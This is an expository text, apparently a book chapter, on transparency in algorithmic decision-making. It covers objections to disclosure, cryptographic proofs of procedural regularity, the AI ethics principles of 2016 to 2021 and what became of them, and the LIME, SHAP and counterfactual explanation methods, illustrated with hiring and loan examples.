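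Other objections concern power. Exposure works by shaming, so it has little effect on an organisation that can ignore public opinion. Ananny and Crawford give the example of data brokers, which buy and sell personal information and have so far withstood calls for openness. An organisation can also hide a damaging record by releasing it among hundreds of reams of paper. And transparency can shift work onto individuals, who must find the information, interpret it and decide what to do.

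Ananny and Crawford suggest looking across a system instead of only inside it. For a hiring screener, this would mean studying the model, the past hiring decisions in its training data, the managers who set the cut-off and the recruiters who act on the scores. Their suggestion is a good reply to anyone who thinks publishing code is enough, but they are also requesting more information. The limits on understanding don't apply to every system, and Robodebt's critics needed only to see the rule. Some of the other limits are faults in a particular disclosure. For example, a regulator that receives hundreds of reams of paper can demand a searchable file.

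Disclosing information is easier than giving readers the skill and motive to use it. *Transparent to whom* (2018) concludes that nobody can hold algorithms accountable without a critical audience. ProPublica's reporters were such an audience for COMPAS, but they had time, a statistical method and a public-records law to help them, and most systems never attract that kind of attention.

### Information for users, developers and the public

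Users also need information about a system to decide how far to rely on it. They should trust it where it is usually right and overrule it where it is often wrong, but they cannot tell these situations apart without knowing its error rates and limits. The supplier should therefore disclose them.

Suppose a screener agrees with experienced recruiters 90 percent of the time on warehouse jobs but only 60 percent on management jobs. Because most applications are for warehouse jobs, the overall agreement rate is 85 percent. A recruiter who knows only that rate will trust the screener too much when filling management jobs.

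The argument from informed choice assumes that users will read the information, understand it and act on it. Experiments have tested this assumption for explanations of individual outputs, with mixed results. The assumption is more reasonable for recruiters, whom an employer can train and pay to check the figures, than for customers comparing dozens of products. Applicants usually can't choose their screener, so information meant to support that choice is of very little use to them.

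Developers need information to find faults, and a manufacturer's assurance is a poor substitute for it. Kroll and colleagues recount, for example, that the Therac-25 radiation machine won approval based on its manufacturer's claims. In the 1980s, a subtle software bug in the machine gave patients unsafe doses, causing six accidents and three deaths.

Downstream developers also need transparency, because faults in a foundation model can pass into their products, and often only the supplier has the records needed to trace them. The supplier should therefore share what a careful developer would need to know. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) examined 13 developers and found that none adequately disclosed how far a model's training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate it. A model trained on the test questions may score well because it has memorized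 the answers. Without this disclosure, a company building a hiring screener on a model cannot tell how much of the model's score reflects real ability.

Wan and colleagues also argue that transparency about AI companies is necessary for good corporate governance, for competition and for limiting harm to society. Lawmakers, researchers and competitors cannot respond to facts they do not have. Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to bring out the facts on many of the least disclosed subjects, so they suggest that governments consider intervening.

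Competition is the most disputed part of this argument. A company may invest in a better method only because it can keep the method from rivals, so disclosure could weaken the competition it is supposed to help. But a rival trying to copy a model seldom needs the facts that a legislature needs, such as how much energy the model uses or what harm it has caused. Training data is a harder case, because it matters both to rivals and to people whose work or personal details it contains. Wan and colleagues themselves leave open the questions of when transparency truly conflicts with other values and what burdens it imposes.

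### Gaming, trade secrets, privacy and security

Publishing useful information about a system can also help people cheat it. If the tax authority published the signs of fraud it looks for, cheats would remove those signs from their returns, and the signs would stop predicting fraud. Kroll and colleagues call this "gaming" and note that it is easiest when a system relies on something people can change with little effort. For example, if applicants learn that a screening system rewards the phrase "led a team", many will soon add it to their applications.

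Applicants can respond to a published rule without gaming it. If the screener rewards a forklift certificate and applicants earn one, the employer gets better-qualified workers. Vredenburgh would therefore explain what causes good results and leave out the proxies, the stand-ins that a system measures because they are convenient. This works well for the certificate but not for the phrase, because the honest explanation would be that the system rewards a phrase. The employer then has a reason to change the rule as well as to hide it.

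One objection to transparency is that it can expose trade secrets, the issue that divided Houston's teachers from SAS. A company can lose the value of its work if competitors learn its formula, but an affected person may need part of the formula to check a decision. Transparency can also compromise privacy. Explaining why a lender preferred one applicant may reveal another's debts, and publishing training data may expose thousands of people who have no part in the dispute. The security objection, that disclosure can help people cause harm, long predates computers. Leonardo da Vinci refused to publish his submarine designs because he feared that people would use them to commit murder at sea.

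A common reply to all these objections is to give different information to different people. Lazar notes that an army can't explain its targeting to the enemy but can explain it to elected representatives in a secure room. *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data* (2018) considers the objections from privacy, gaming, competition and complexity and recommends full transparency only to oversight bodies, at least for now.

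Limited disclosure still requires the public to trust the people who see the confidential information, and an inspector's assurance may do little to comfort an applicant who suspects favouritism. The inspector also needs enough staff, skill and independence to notice a problem.

### The charge of a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, object that people demand more transparency from machines than from one another. They review evidence that human decisions are often opaque, even to the people who make them. For example, a recruiter may sincerely cite an applicant's experience as the reason for a decision that was actually based on the applicant's accent. They conclude that some proposals for explainable AI set an unrealistically high standard. In their view, people justify their conduct with everyday reasons, without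 describing their brain activity, so a decision tool should not have to provide a deeper kind of explanation.

Psychological research supports part of this view. Emma Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, described work by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues on why people worry more about algorithms than about judges, recruiters and doctors, who also do not have to explain every decision. The researchers suggest that people wrongly believe they understand how other humans decide.

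Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the objection to two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and the second is that, if so, it is a mistake to want opaque AI to be more transparent. Hill disputes the second premise. Humans and AI systems are opaque in different ways, and people may reasonably worry about the unfamiliar kind of opacity even if AI is no more opaque than humans. A recruiter's hidden motives probably resemble ones other people know from experience, whereas a model may rely on a pattern that no human would think of.

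Lazar challenges the comparison. An institution can explain a human decision without knowing what the official was thinking, by showing which procedure the official followed, what evidence they used and whether similar cases had similar results. An organisation can answer the same questions about a computer system, and he thinks it should. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh go further and defend a higher standard for algorithms in two kinds of situation.

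Scale is one good reason for a higher standard. If ten employers each have a biased recruiter, the recruiters' biases may differ, and an applicant whom one rejects may succeed with another. If all ten use the same automated screener, it may reject the same applicant ten times for the same reason. Lazar similarly argues that Northpointe's chief executive could affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to adopt a different idea of fairness for COMPAS.

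Programs are also easier to test than people. A researcher can run a model again with one fact changed, thousands of times, but cannot ask a recruiter to forget an applicant and start afresh. It may therefore be reasonable to expect more transparency from programs than from people. Zerilli and colleagues are still right that an opaque machine is not automatically worse than the people it replaces. An employer that abandons a screening program because nobody can explain it may return to recruiters whose decisions are just as hard to explain and more biased.

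### Proving that one rule applied to everyone

Kroll and colleagues propose a way to check a secret system without publishing it. They argue that even if an agency publishes its rule, people may still wonder whether it used that rule in their case. They want to guarantee what they call procedural regularity, which means that an organisation fixed its rule before it knew whom the rule would affect and then applied it to everyone.

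Their method relies on two tools from cryptography. A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. The organisation turns a file into a short code and publishes the code, which reveals nothing about the file. The organisation can later open the envelope with a digital key, and it cannot swap in a different file without detection. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A hiring company could combine the tools as follows:

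1. Before applications open, the company publishes a commitment to its scoring rule.
2. For each applicant, it publishes a commitment to the facts that it fed into the rule and another to the result.
3. It publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule, applied to the committed facts, gives the committed result.
4. Applicants check the proof, and check that everyone's proof refers to the same commitment to the rule.
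5. If someone sues, a court can order the company to open the commitments.

A toy example, which uses a scheme that the cryptographer Torben Pedersen published in 1991, shows how a person can check a calculation without seeing all of it. Suppose a screener gives 2 points for each year of experience and 3 for each certificate, and its maker wants to keep these weights secret. The maker picks a random number for each weight, say 5 and 4. For each weight it calculates 2^weight × 3^random number and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23:

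- Experience: 2² × 3⁵ = 972, which leaves 6.
- Certificates: 2³ × 3⁴ = 648, which leaves 4.

The maker publishes the 6 and the 4. These are its commitments. Any weight could have produced either number with a suitable random number, so they give nothing away. An applicant with three years of experience and one certificate scores 9 points. The maker tells her the score and also the number 19, which it gets by combining the random numbers in the same way (3 × 5 + 1 × 4). She can then make two calculations:

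- From the published commitments: 6³ × 4 = 864, which leaves 13.
- From the numbers she received: 2⁹ × 3¹⁹ also leaves 13.

The match links her score to the hidden weights, and every other applicant can test a score against the same 6 and 4. With numbers this small, the maker could cheat by searching for other weights that fit, so real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long to make the search impractical. This simple example also reveals too much, because two applicants with different records could pool their numbers and work out both weights. A full zero-knowledge proof would hide the score as well and show only, for example, that it fell below the cut-off.

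Publishing a system's code is not enough to show that its random choices are fair. The US Diversity Visa Lottery awards up to 50,000 permanent resident visas a year, partly by putting applicants in random order. Some applicants suspect that the government favours its friends, and that suspicion may expose winners to reprisals at home. Even if the lottery's code were public, nobody could repeat a draw to check it, because the program generates new random numbers each time it runs. An official could also rerun it until the preferred people won.

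Kroll and colleagues would make the program calculate all its random choices from one starting number, called a seed. The agency would commit in advance to a secret number, and each applicant would add another on the form. To produce the seed, the program would combine these with something the agency cannot change, such as an identification number. Neither side could then choose the result, and an inspector could repeat the draw exactly. Insiders have rigged draws before. An employee of the association behind the American lottery game Hot Lotto went to prison for installing software that helped him buy winning tickets.

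A valid set of proofs shows that the rule existed before the decisions, was the same for everyone, and produced the stated results. It doesn't show that the rule is lawful or sensible. A company could commit to rejecting everyone from one neighbourhood and prove that it had done so. The company can also prove some facts about the rule itself, such as that changing an applicant's gender would not change the score. But a rule could pass that test and still penalise career breaks, which women take more often.

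A proof also does not show that the facts used are true. If a clerk enters the wrong criminal record, the proof will still confirm that the score was calculated correctly from that record. It does not give the applicant the reasons for the rule, and it cannot show what a manager does with the score afterwards. A company might also refuse to open its commitments, and Kroll and colleagues suggest that a court could then assume the contents are damaging to the company.

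Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023) extend the idea by showing how the designer of an auction or similar mechanism can keep its rules hidden while proving to participants that it has the promised incentives, for example that they gain nothing by bidding dishonestly. Applying the method to machine learning takes a lot of computation because the proof must cover a very large number of calculations. One group of researchers built proofs about how a model was trained, using logistic regression, a simple kind of statistical model. A summary on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's site called the work a first step, and the researchers still wanted to reduce the cryptographic overhead.

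### What a rejected applicant and others need

Suppose a retailer receives 2,000 applications for warehouse jobs, 1,200 from men and 800 from women. Screening software from an outside supplier, which runs on another company's foundation model, scores each application from 0 to 100, and the retailer interviews everyone who scores 50 or more. One applicant scores 41 and receives a standard rejection email.

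The screener passes 360 men (30 percent) and 168 women (21 percent), so women pass at 70 percent of the men's rate. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission treats a rate below 80 percent of the highest group's as a sign of possible discrimination. Even a good explanation of her own score would not show the applicant this disparity. The commission could find it without knowing how the screener works, though it would then want the retailer's reasons for using the screener.

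| Recipient | What they need | What would be of little use |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected applicant | Notice that a program scored her, the facts it used, the main reasons for the score, and a way to correct errors or appeal | The model's parameters or its average accuracy |
| Retailer's recruiter | Error rates for each type of job, known weaknesses, and authority to overrule a score | The source code |
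| Supplier's engineers | Failed cases, records of the training data and model version, and test results for the foundation model with any overlap with its training data | A plain-language summary for applicants |
| Regulator | Pass rates by group, evidence that scores predict performance at work, and access for testing | An explanation of one applicant's score |
| Journalists and researchers | Which employers use the screener, pass rates by group, and audit results with their methods | Individual applications, which would also invade privacy |

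The most useful information for the applicant may be the facts the screener used about her, rather than anything about the model. Perhaps the online form dropped her last job, and the screener scored her as having no warehouse experience. She could discover this by comparing those facts with her CV. A cryptographic proof would confirm only that the screener had applied the same rule to her faulty record as to other applicants' records. To get a fair score, she would need someone at the retailer to correct the record and run the screener again.

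## Statements of principle, 2016 to 2021, and what became of them

Between 2016 and 2021, companies, governments and international bodies turned the demands of the workshops and campaigns into lists of principles for AI. A typical list named five to ten values, such as fairness, privacy and transparency, and explained each in a paragraph or less. Hardly any had legal force. The lawyer Jessica Fjeld recalled that in early 2018 she seemed to hear of a new set "every other day" (*Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles*, Berkman Klein Center, 2020).

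### Who wrote the lists

In September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI, which soon admitted charities and universities. One of its founding tenets was that people should be able to understand how AI systems operate. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, invited researchers and executives to a meeting at Asilomar in California. They agreed on 23 principles, keeping only those that at least 90 percent of the participants supported. Several dealt with machines more intelligent than people and had little to do with the disputes over risk scores.

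Google published its principles in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. It set out seven aims and promised not to build weapons, or surveillance tools that violated international norms. Microsoft had named six principles earlier that year, including transparency.

The Université de Montréal consulted more widely, holding public meetings that drew over 500 residents, experts and others, according to *Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Barcelona research centre CIDOB. The resulting *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) addresses ten principles to any person, company or politician willing to adopt them.

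International bodies followed in 2019. In April, 52 experts appointed by the European Commission published guidelines for trustworthy AI, with transparency as one of seven requirements. In May the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which it calls the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Forty-two countries signed up at the start. OECD recommendations are not legally binding, but countries that sign up are expected to do their best to follow them. In November 2021 all 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, adopted its *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021). The United States was not a member at the time.

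### What a bank would have to do

Nearly all these documents mention transparency or something close to it, but they would place quite different duties on a bank that refuses a loan because of a computer-generated score. The table compares four of the documents.

| Statement | Main provisions on transparency | What the bank would owe |
|---|---|---|
| Asilomar (2017) | If an AI system causes harm, it should be possible to find out why. AI used in court decisions needs an explanation that a competent human authority can audit. | Records good enough for an investigation, if a wrongful refusal counts as harm. It would owe the applicant nothing in the ordinary case. |
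| Montréal (2018) | People should know when an AI system made a decision about them. The decision must be justifiable in language they understand. Authorities must have access to the code. | Notice, the most important factors in plain language, and the code if a regulator wants it. |
| OECD (2019) | People should know they are dealing with AI, be able to understand the outcome, and be able to challenge it using plain information on the factors and logic. | Notice, and a plain account of the factors and logic that the applicant can use in a challenge. |
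| UNESCO (2021) | People should know when an algorithm informed a decision. They should have access to the reasons if it affects their rights, and be able to take the matter to someone who can correct it. | Notice, reasons, and a named member of staff with the power to change the decision. |

The Montréal Declaration is the strictest of the four, although none of its ten principles is called transparency. The relevant provisions come under "democratic participation". One requires that systems making decisions about a person's life or reputation be intelligible to their creators. Taken literally, this would stop the bank from using the neural network described earlier. Under another provision, the justification for a decision should take the same form as a human's would for the same kind of decision, which is close to what Zerilli and colleagues later recommended. A human must also make the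 final decision "where time and circumstance permit", but a bank handling thousands of applications a day would probably claim that they do not.

The OECD text gives the bank more discretion, because all the information has to be "appropriate to the context" and consistent with the state of the art, and the bank would usually decide what that means. UNESCO's text also allows for context, but it contains the provision most likely to help an applicant whose record is wrong, because it gives her someone who can correct it. None of the four passages expressly requires the bank to publish its refusal rates for men and women, so a regulator looking for discrimination would have to rely on other provisions or on the law.

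### Counting the principles

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, tried to find every set of ethical guidelines for AI that an institution had published. No database of such documents existed, so they started with four web pages of links, which gave them 27 documents. Google searches for phrases such as "AI principles" added 28 more, the references in those documents led to another 17, and 12 were published during the analysis, up to 23 April 2019, bringing the total to 84. Two researchers labelled the passages in each document and grouped the labels into eleven principles.

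Transparency was the most common principle, appearing in 73 of the 84 documents. Justice and fairness appeared in 68, privacy in 47, sustainability in 14 and solidarity in 6.

The figure of 73 overstates the agreement, because the researchers counted any document that mentioned at least one of several related ideas, including explainability, interpretability, communication and disclosure. A company's promise to communicate clearly with customers could count the same as a campaign group's demand for source code. Jobin and colleagues acknowledged this and devoted much of their article to the differences. Different documents called on organisations to disclose their source code, their use of data, the limits of a system, who was responsible for it, or how much they had invested in AI. Most treated transparency as a way to reduce harm and improve AI, and only a few connected it with democracy.

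The proposed methods also varied with who was writing. Data protection offices and non-profits were the main supporters of audits, while companies proposed most of the technical solutions. This is unsurprising, since an audit lets an outsider find fault with a company, while a technical tool usually leaves the company in charge.

IBM, Microsoft and Intel each appear twice in the list of 84 documents, and AI Now appears three times, so the list contains fewer than 84 independent opinions. The researchers could include only documents in English, German, French, Italian or Greek. The United States and the United Kingdom together produced 34 of the documents, and no African or South American country had issued one of its own.

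Fjeld and four colleagues reviewed a smaller set of 36 prominent documents in *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), seeking a mix of authors and regions that included China and Latin America. Transparency and explainability appeared in 34 of the 36, and fairness in all of them. They grouped eight demands under transparency, including open source code, regular reporting, and notice when a person is dealing with an AI system or when one has made a decision about them. A hand-picked sample cannot show how common a principle is among all guidelines. But the two groups chose their documents differently and reached much the same result, so the word "transparency" probably was popular, though there was much less agreement on what organisations should disclose.

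### Why principles worked better in medicine

Several of the lists resemble the four principles of medical ethics, which are respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. Brent Mittelstadt, a researcher at the University of Oxford, thought the resemblance misleading. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that AI development lacks four things that help doctors put their principles into practice:

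- **A common aim.** Doctors and patients both want the patient to get better, and doctors have a fiduciary duty, meaning a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. The companies that build AI owe such duties mainly to their shareholders.
- **A professional history.** Medical codes have changed over centuries in response to new treatments and to scandals. AI developers come from many fields and have no comparable record of what a good developer does.
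- **Tested methods.** Hospitals have ethics committees and written policies that turn a principle into a rule for a particular case. Methods for building values into software exist, but researchers had tried them mostly in universities.
- **Sanctions.** A doctor can lose the licence to practise. The Association for Computing Machinery can expel a member who breaks its code, but the member can carry on working.

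Mittelstadt also cited evidence that codes do little by themselves. One study found that the Association's code had little effect on the everyday decisions of software engineers and students. A review of research on unethical behaviour at work found that merely having a code had no discernible effect. Codes made a difference only when organisations enforced them and built them into their culture.

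His other objection was that agreement on a word can hide disagreement about what to do. Northpointe and ProPublica, for example, could both have signed a promise that risk scores would be fair and still disagreed about whether COMPAS was. Principles can also conflict. Jobin and colleagues noted that collecting more varied data to reduce bias is hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their data.

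A defender of principles could reply that medicine did not start with all four advantages either. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and American rules on research followed the Tuskegee study, in which doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. The computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates compares AI principles with the Belmont Report, which came out of the American reforms. *Responsible AI & AI Governance* (Baeza-Yates, 2026), a set of slides, pairs each of the report's three values with a procedure, such as informed consent for autonomy. On this view, the lists of 2018 and 2019 were an early stage, and procedures would follow.

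This is a fair reply, but the medical procedures came with laws and institutions that could enforce them. Mittelstadt accepted that the principled approach could count as a success if it led to regulation with clear duties to users and to the people whose data a system uses. He also recommended licensing the developers of high-risk systems, which would provide the missing sanction.

### Ethics washing

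Some critics thought many of the lists were meant to prevent such laws. In a 2018 essay on ethics as "an escape from regulation", the political scientist Ben Wagner argued that companies were offering voluntary ethics in place of binding rules. He still saw a place for voluntary ethics if it included outside participation and independent oversight and left legal rights intact. Mittelstadt agreed that a company's promise to regulate itself gives lawmakers a reason to hold back. An unenforceable promise places little burden on the company and may improve its reputation at once.

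The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the European Commission's expert group, made a similar charge. He and a colleague had spent months drafting "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, including lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, and AI that people can no longer understand or control. In a newspaper article published when the guidelines came out in April 2019, he wrote that the group's chairman, a former Nokia executive, had asked him to remove the word "non-negotiable", and that the red lines became "critical concerns". He called the result lukewarm and deliberately vague, but also thought it was the best starting point available anywhere.

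The best-known failure of an AI ethics body was at Google. On 26 March 2019 the company announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on questions raised by its AI principles. More than two thousand employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender people and immigrants. Another member resigned. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before its first meeting.

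Critics took the episode as proof of ethics washing, because Google had chosen the council's members, could ignore their advice and could close the council whenever it liked. It is weaker evidence than they suggested, because a dispute over membership ended the council before it had reviewed a project, and nobody knows whether Google would have listened. The episode does show how insecure an advisory body is when its existence depends on the company it advises.

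For *Companies Committed to Responsible AI* (2021), the philosopher Paul de Laat searched the web for signs that 24 companies had acted on their published commitments. He found that only about half had taken concrete steps. Three of the largest had done the most, mainly by developing software tools and giving them away, and he thought the charge of ethics washing did not fit them. About ten of the 24 had also called publicly for government regulation, usually of high-risk uses only. This suggests that not every company wanted to avoid regulation, although a company can support a law in general and still lobby against its details. Because a web search finds only what companies choose to publish, the study may have missed private work and counted tools that a company's own engineers rarely used.

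In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), the legal scholar Elettra Bietti accepted that companies misuse the language of ethics, but argued that critics who therefore dismiss ethics altogether give up a way of reasoning they need themselves. For example, someone who calls Google's council a sham is relying on an idea of what a proper one would be.

### Whether the principles prepared the ground for laws

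Supporters also argue that the lists gave lawmakers and standards bodies a shared vocabulary, so that later rules came sooner and were more consistent with one another. The wording of the laws, especially their definitions, partly supports this.

The 2019 OECD text defined an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The US National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which coordinates federal research, uses almost the same definition. In November 2023 the OECD revised its definition, partly to cover systems that generate text and images. The new version refers to "explicit or implicit objectives" and to a system that "infers, from the input it receives" how to produce its output. Both phrases appear in the European Union's AI Act of 2024.

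The transparency clauses carried over less directly. The AI Act's preamble repeats the seven requirements of the Commission's expert group, including transparency, but describes them as non-binding. The enforceable duties are in the articles, which are much longer and more specific.

At least one principle also seems to have borrowed from law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a privacy law adopted in 2016, gave people a right to meaningful information about the logic involved in certain automated decisions. The OECD clause of 2019 likewise refers to "meaningful information" and to the "logic" behind a decision.

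Metzinger's red lines were only partly adopted. The AI Act banned some forms of social scoring, five years after the expert group had softened that red line. The Act does not cover autonomous weapons, because it exempts military uses. AI that people cannot understand is still legal, subject to conditions.

The OECD concluded in a 2024 review that its Recommendation had been a significant and useful reference for national policy. The OECD is not the most neutral judge of its own work, but the shared definitions are hard to explain unless lawmakers drew on the Recommendation. The shared definitions do not show that the laws would have come later, or been weaker, without the principles. The EU had been regulating automated decisions since the 1990s and might well have regulated AI anyway.

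### Revisions and withdrawals, 2022 to 2026

Some organisations later made their lists more precise. In October 2022 the US policy council of the Association for Computing Machinery replaced its seven principles of 2017 with nine. Baeza-Yates's comparison shows that the new list separates transparency from interpretability and explanation, which the OECD and UNESCO had put under a single heading. This separation makes it harder for an organisation to call itself transparent just because it explains a few individual decisions.

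The OECD rewrote its transparency clause in May 2024, with mixed results for the refused loan applicant. The bank should now describe its system's capabilities and limitations in general terms. Its information about a decision should cover the sources of data as well as the factors and logic, but the bank has to supply this information only "where feasible and useful". In the 2019 text, a plain account of the factors and logic was part of the applicant's means of challenging a refusal. The 2024 text still says that she should receive information enabling a challenge, but no longer specifies what it must contain or that it must be easy to understand. A bank using a neural network could argue that a plain account of the logic is not feasible, and the applicant would find it harder to prove the bank wrong than under the 2019 wording.

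In February 2025 Google removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. Two of its executives wrote in a blog post that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together to support national security. The pledge seems to have influenced at least one expensive decision. In October 2018 Google withdrew from bidding for a large Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure that the work would comply with its principles. Google was still able to drop the pledge without anyone's permission.

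The same month, about sixty countries supported the closing statement of an international AI summit in Paris, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign it. The statement called for AI to be open, inclusive, transparent, ethical and safe, among other things. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned in his speech at the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. Both countries had adopted the OECD principles in 2019, and neither withdrew from them.

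Tollon and Vallor link these reversals to the race to sell generative AI, which began in 2022 and made restraint less commercially rewarding. They also note that the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that February and removed bias and freedom of speech from its remit. The timing fits their explanation, but Google and the British government both cited national security, so competition between states may have mattered as much as competition between companies.

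The OECD has since built on its principles with guidance on how companies should check for and deal with harms from AI. The 2026 edition of the principles' official text lists no revision after May 2024, and the next report on how well governments are following it is due by 2029.

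## Explaining a model's decisions: the methods and how they fared in tests

The statements of principle included a promise to give people the reasons for automated decisions, but no method for getting those reasons from a model with thousands or billions of parameters. Computer scientists were already working on that problem, and between 2016 and 2018 they published three methods that other researchers then used widely. All three explain one decision at a time, and can do so from how the model's output changes when its inputs change, without a readable account of its inner workings.

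### Three explanations of one refused loan

Suppose a bank's model uses an applicant's yearly income and existing debt, both in thousands of dollars, and the number of payments she missed in the past year:

score = 20 + income − debt − (debt × missed payments) / 2

The last term makes a missed payment more damaging for people who owe more. The bank lends to anyone who scores 50 or above. An applicant who earns $40,000, owes $20,000 and missed two payments scores 20 + 40 − 20 − 20 = 20, so the bank refuses her. This formula is short enough to understand without special methods, so a reader can use it to check what each method produces.

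Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME fits a simple model that imitates the complicated one, but only in the neighbourhood of a single case:

1. Make many altered copies of the applicant's record, with somewhat different incomes, debts and missed payments.
2. Run the bank's model on every copy and note the scores.
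3. Give more weight to the copies that most resemble the real record.
4. Fit a simple formula, such as a weighted sum of a few inputs, to the weighted results.

In symbols, the explanation is the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the bank's model, π is the weight that each copy gets for its closeness, L is the weighted total of the squared differences between the two models' scores, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues mostly applied this to text and images, where the program deletes words or greys out patches of a picture instead of changing numbers. For the loan applicant, LIME would arrive at something close to this:

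score ≈ 20 + (income − 40) − 2 × (debt − 20) − 10 × (missed payments − 2)

So for people like her, another $1,000 of debt lowers the score by about 2 points, and another missed payment lowers it by about 10. The approximation is less accurate for people unlike her. It gives 70 points to someone who earns $50,000, owes $10,000 and has missed no payments, but the bank's model gives that person 60.

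*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which divides a score among the inputs. SHAP adapts a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a group's winnings among its members. It normally starts from the model's average score. To keep the arithmetic short, this example instead starts from the score of the person with 60 points, which leaves a gap of 40 points to explain.

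The method swaps in the refused applicant's facts one at a time and records each change in the score. Her lower income always takes off 10 points, but the effects of her debt and her missed payments depend on their order. Whichever of those two goes in first takes off 10 points, and the other takes off 20. Each comes before the other in three of the six possible orders of the three facts, so each takes off 15 points on average. Subtracting the three averages from the starting score gives 60 − 10 − 15 − 15 = 20, her actual score.

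The general formula for the contribution of input i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [f(S and i) − f(S)]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every group S of inputs other than i. f(S) is the score when only the inputs in S have the applicant's values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only this way of splitting a score meets three conditions. The contributions must add up to the score, a missing input must get nothing, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input adds at least as much as before in every combination. Calculating the exact values can take a lot of computation. A model with 20 inputs has more than a million combinations, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample. Many also treat the inputs as independent, so they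 may score combinations that rarely occur, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of credit history.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, started from what an affected person might want to do with an explanation: understand the decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. They suggested telling people the smallest change in the facts that would have reversed the result. A program finds it by minimising

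λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the applicant's record, x′ is the altered record and y′ is the score she needs. The program raises λ until the altered record scores close enough to y′. The distance d adds up the changes, after dividing each by how much that input typically varies among applicants (its median absolute deviation). Suppose that figure is $10,000 for income, $10,000 for debt and one for missed payments. Each of these changes would bring the applicant to exactly 50 points:

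- Owing $5,000 instead of $20,000, a distance of 1.5.
- Earning $70,000 instead of $40,000, a distance of 3.
- Owing $10,000 and having no missed payments, also a distance of 3.

The lower debt is the smallest change, so the bank would tell her that it would have lent to her if she had owed $5,000. Wachter and colleagues thought several counterfactuals would often be more helpful than one, because the smallest change is not always the easiest to make.

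| Method | Question | Answer for the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Which inputs matter most for people like her? | Each $1,000 of debt costs about 2 points, and each missed payment about 10 |
| SHAP | How much did each input contribute to her score? | Income −10, debt −15, missed payments −15 |
| Counterfactual | What would have changed the decision? | Owing $5,000 |

These answers are all correct, but someone could easily use one of them for the wrong purpose. Paying off $15,000 would get the applicant the loan, but a clean payment record alone would bring her score only to 40, and she would still be refused. She might think that fixing either problem would help equally, because SHAP attributes the refusal equally to the debt and the missed payments.

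A counterfactual also depends on the choice of distance. Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance test score and race. With an ordinary squared distance, one counterfactual had a grade average below zero. With the distance described above, the method changed the entrance score and left the earlier grades unchanged. It also changed the race of both Black students among the five examples to white, which revealed a racial bias in the network without anyone having to interpret its 941 weights.

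### The case for models that need no explanation

Cynthia Rudin, the Duke University computer scientist who had also investigated COMPAS, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that such methods address the wrong problem. An explanation from a second, simpler model cannot always agree with the original. If it did, the bank could use the simple model instead. If the two agree for 90 percent of applicants, the explanation is wrong for the other 10 percent, and an applicant cannot know whether she is among them.

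Rudin wanted organisations to use models that people can read from the start. Her main example was a list of rules for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested within two years:

- If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
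- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A program called CORELS produced the list from the Florida data that ProPublica had collected. It searched for the rules that minimise

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, a rule is kept only if it reduces error by at least one percentage point. On those data, the list had error rates similar to COMPAS's, which uses more than 130 facts. A defendant could check the list in seconds. A critic could see that it flags a 19-year-old man with no criminal record and ask whether a court should accept that.

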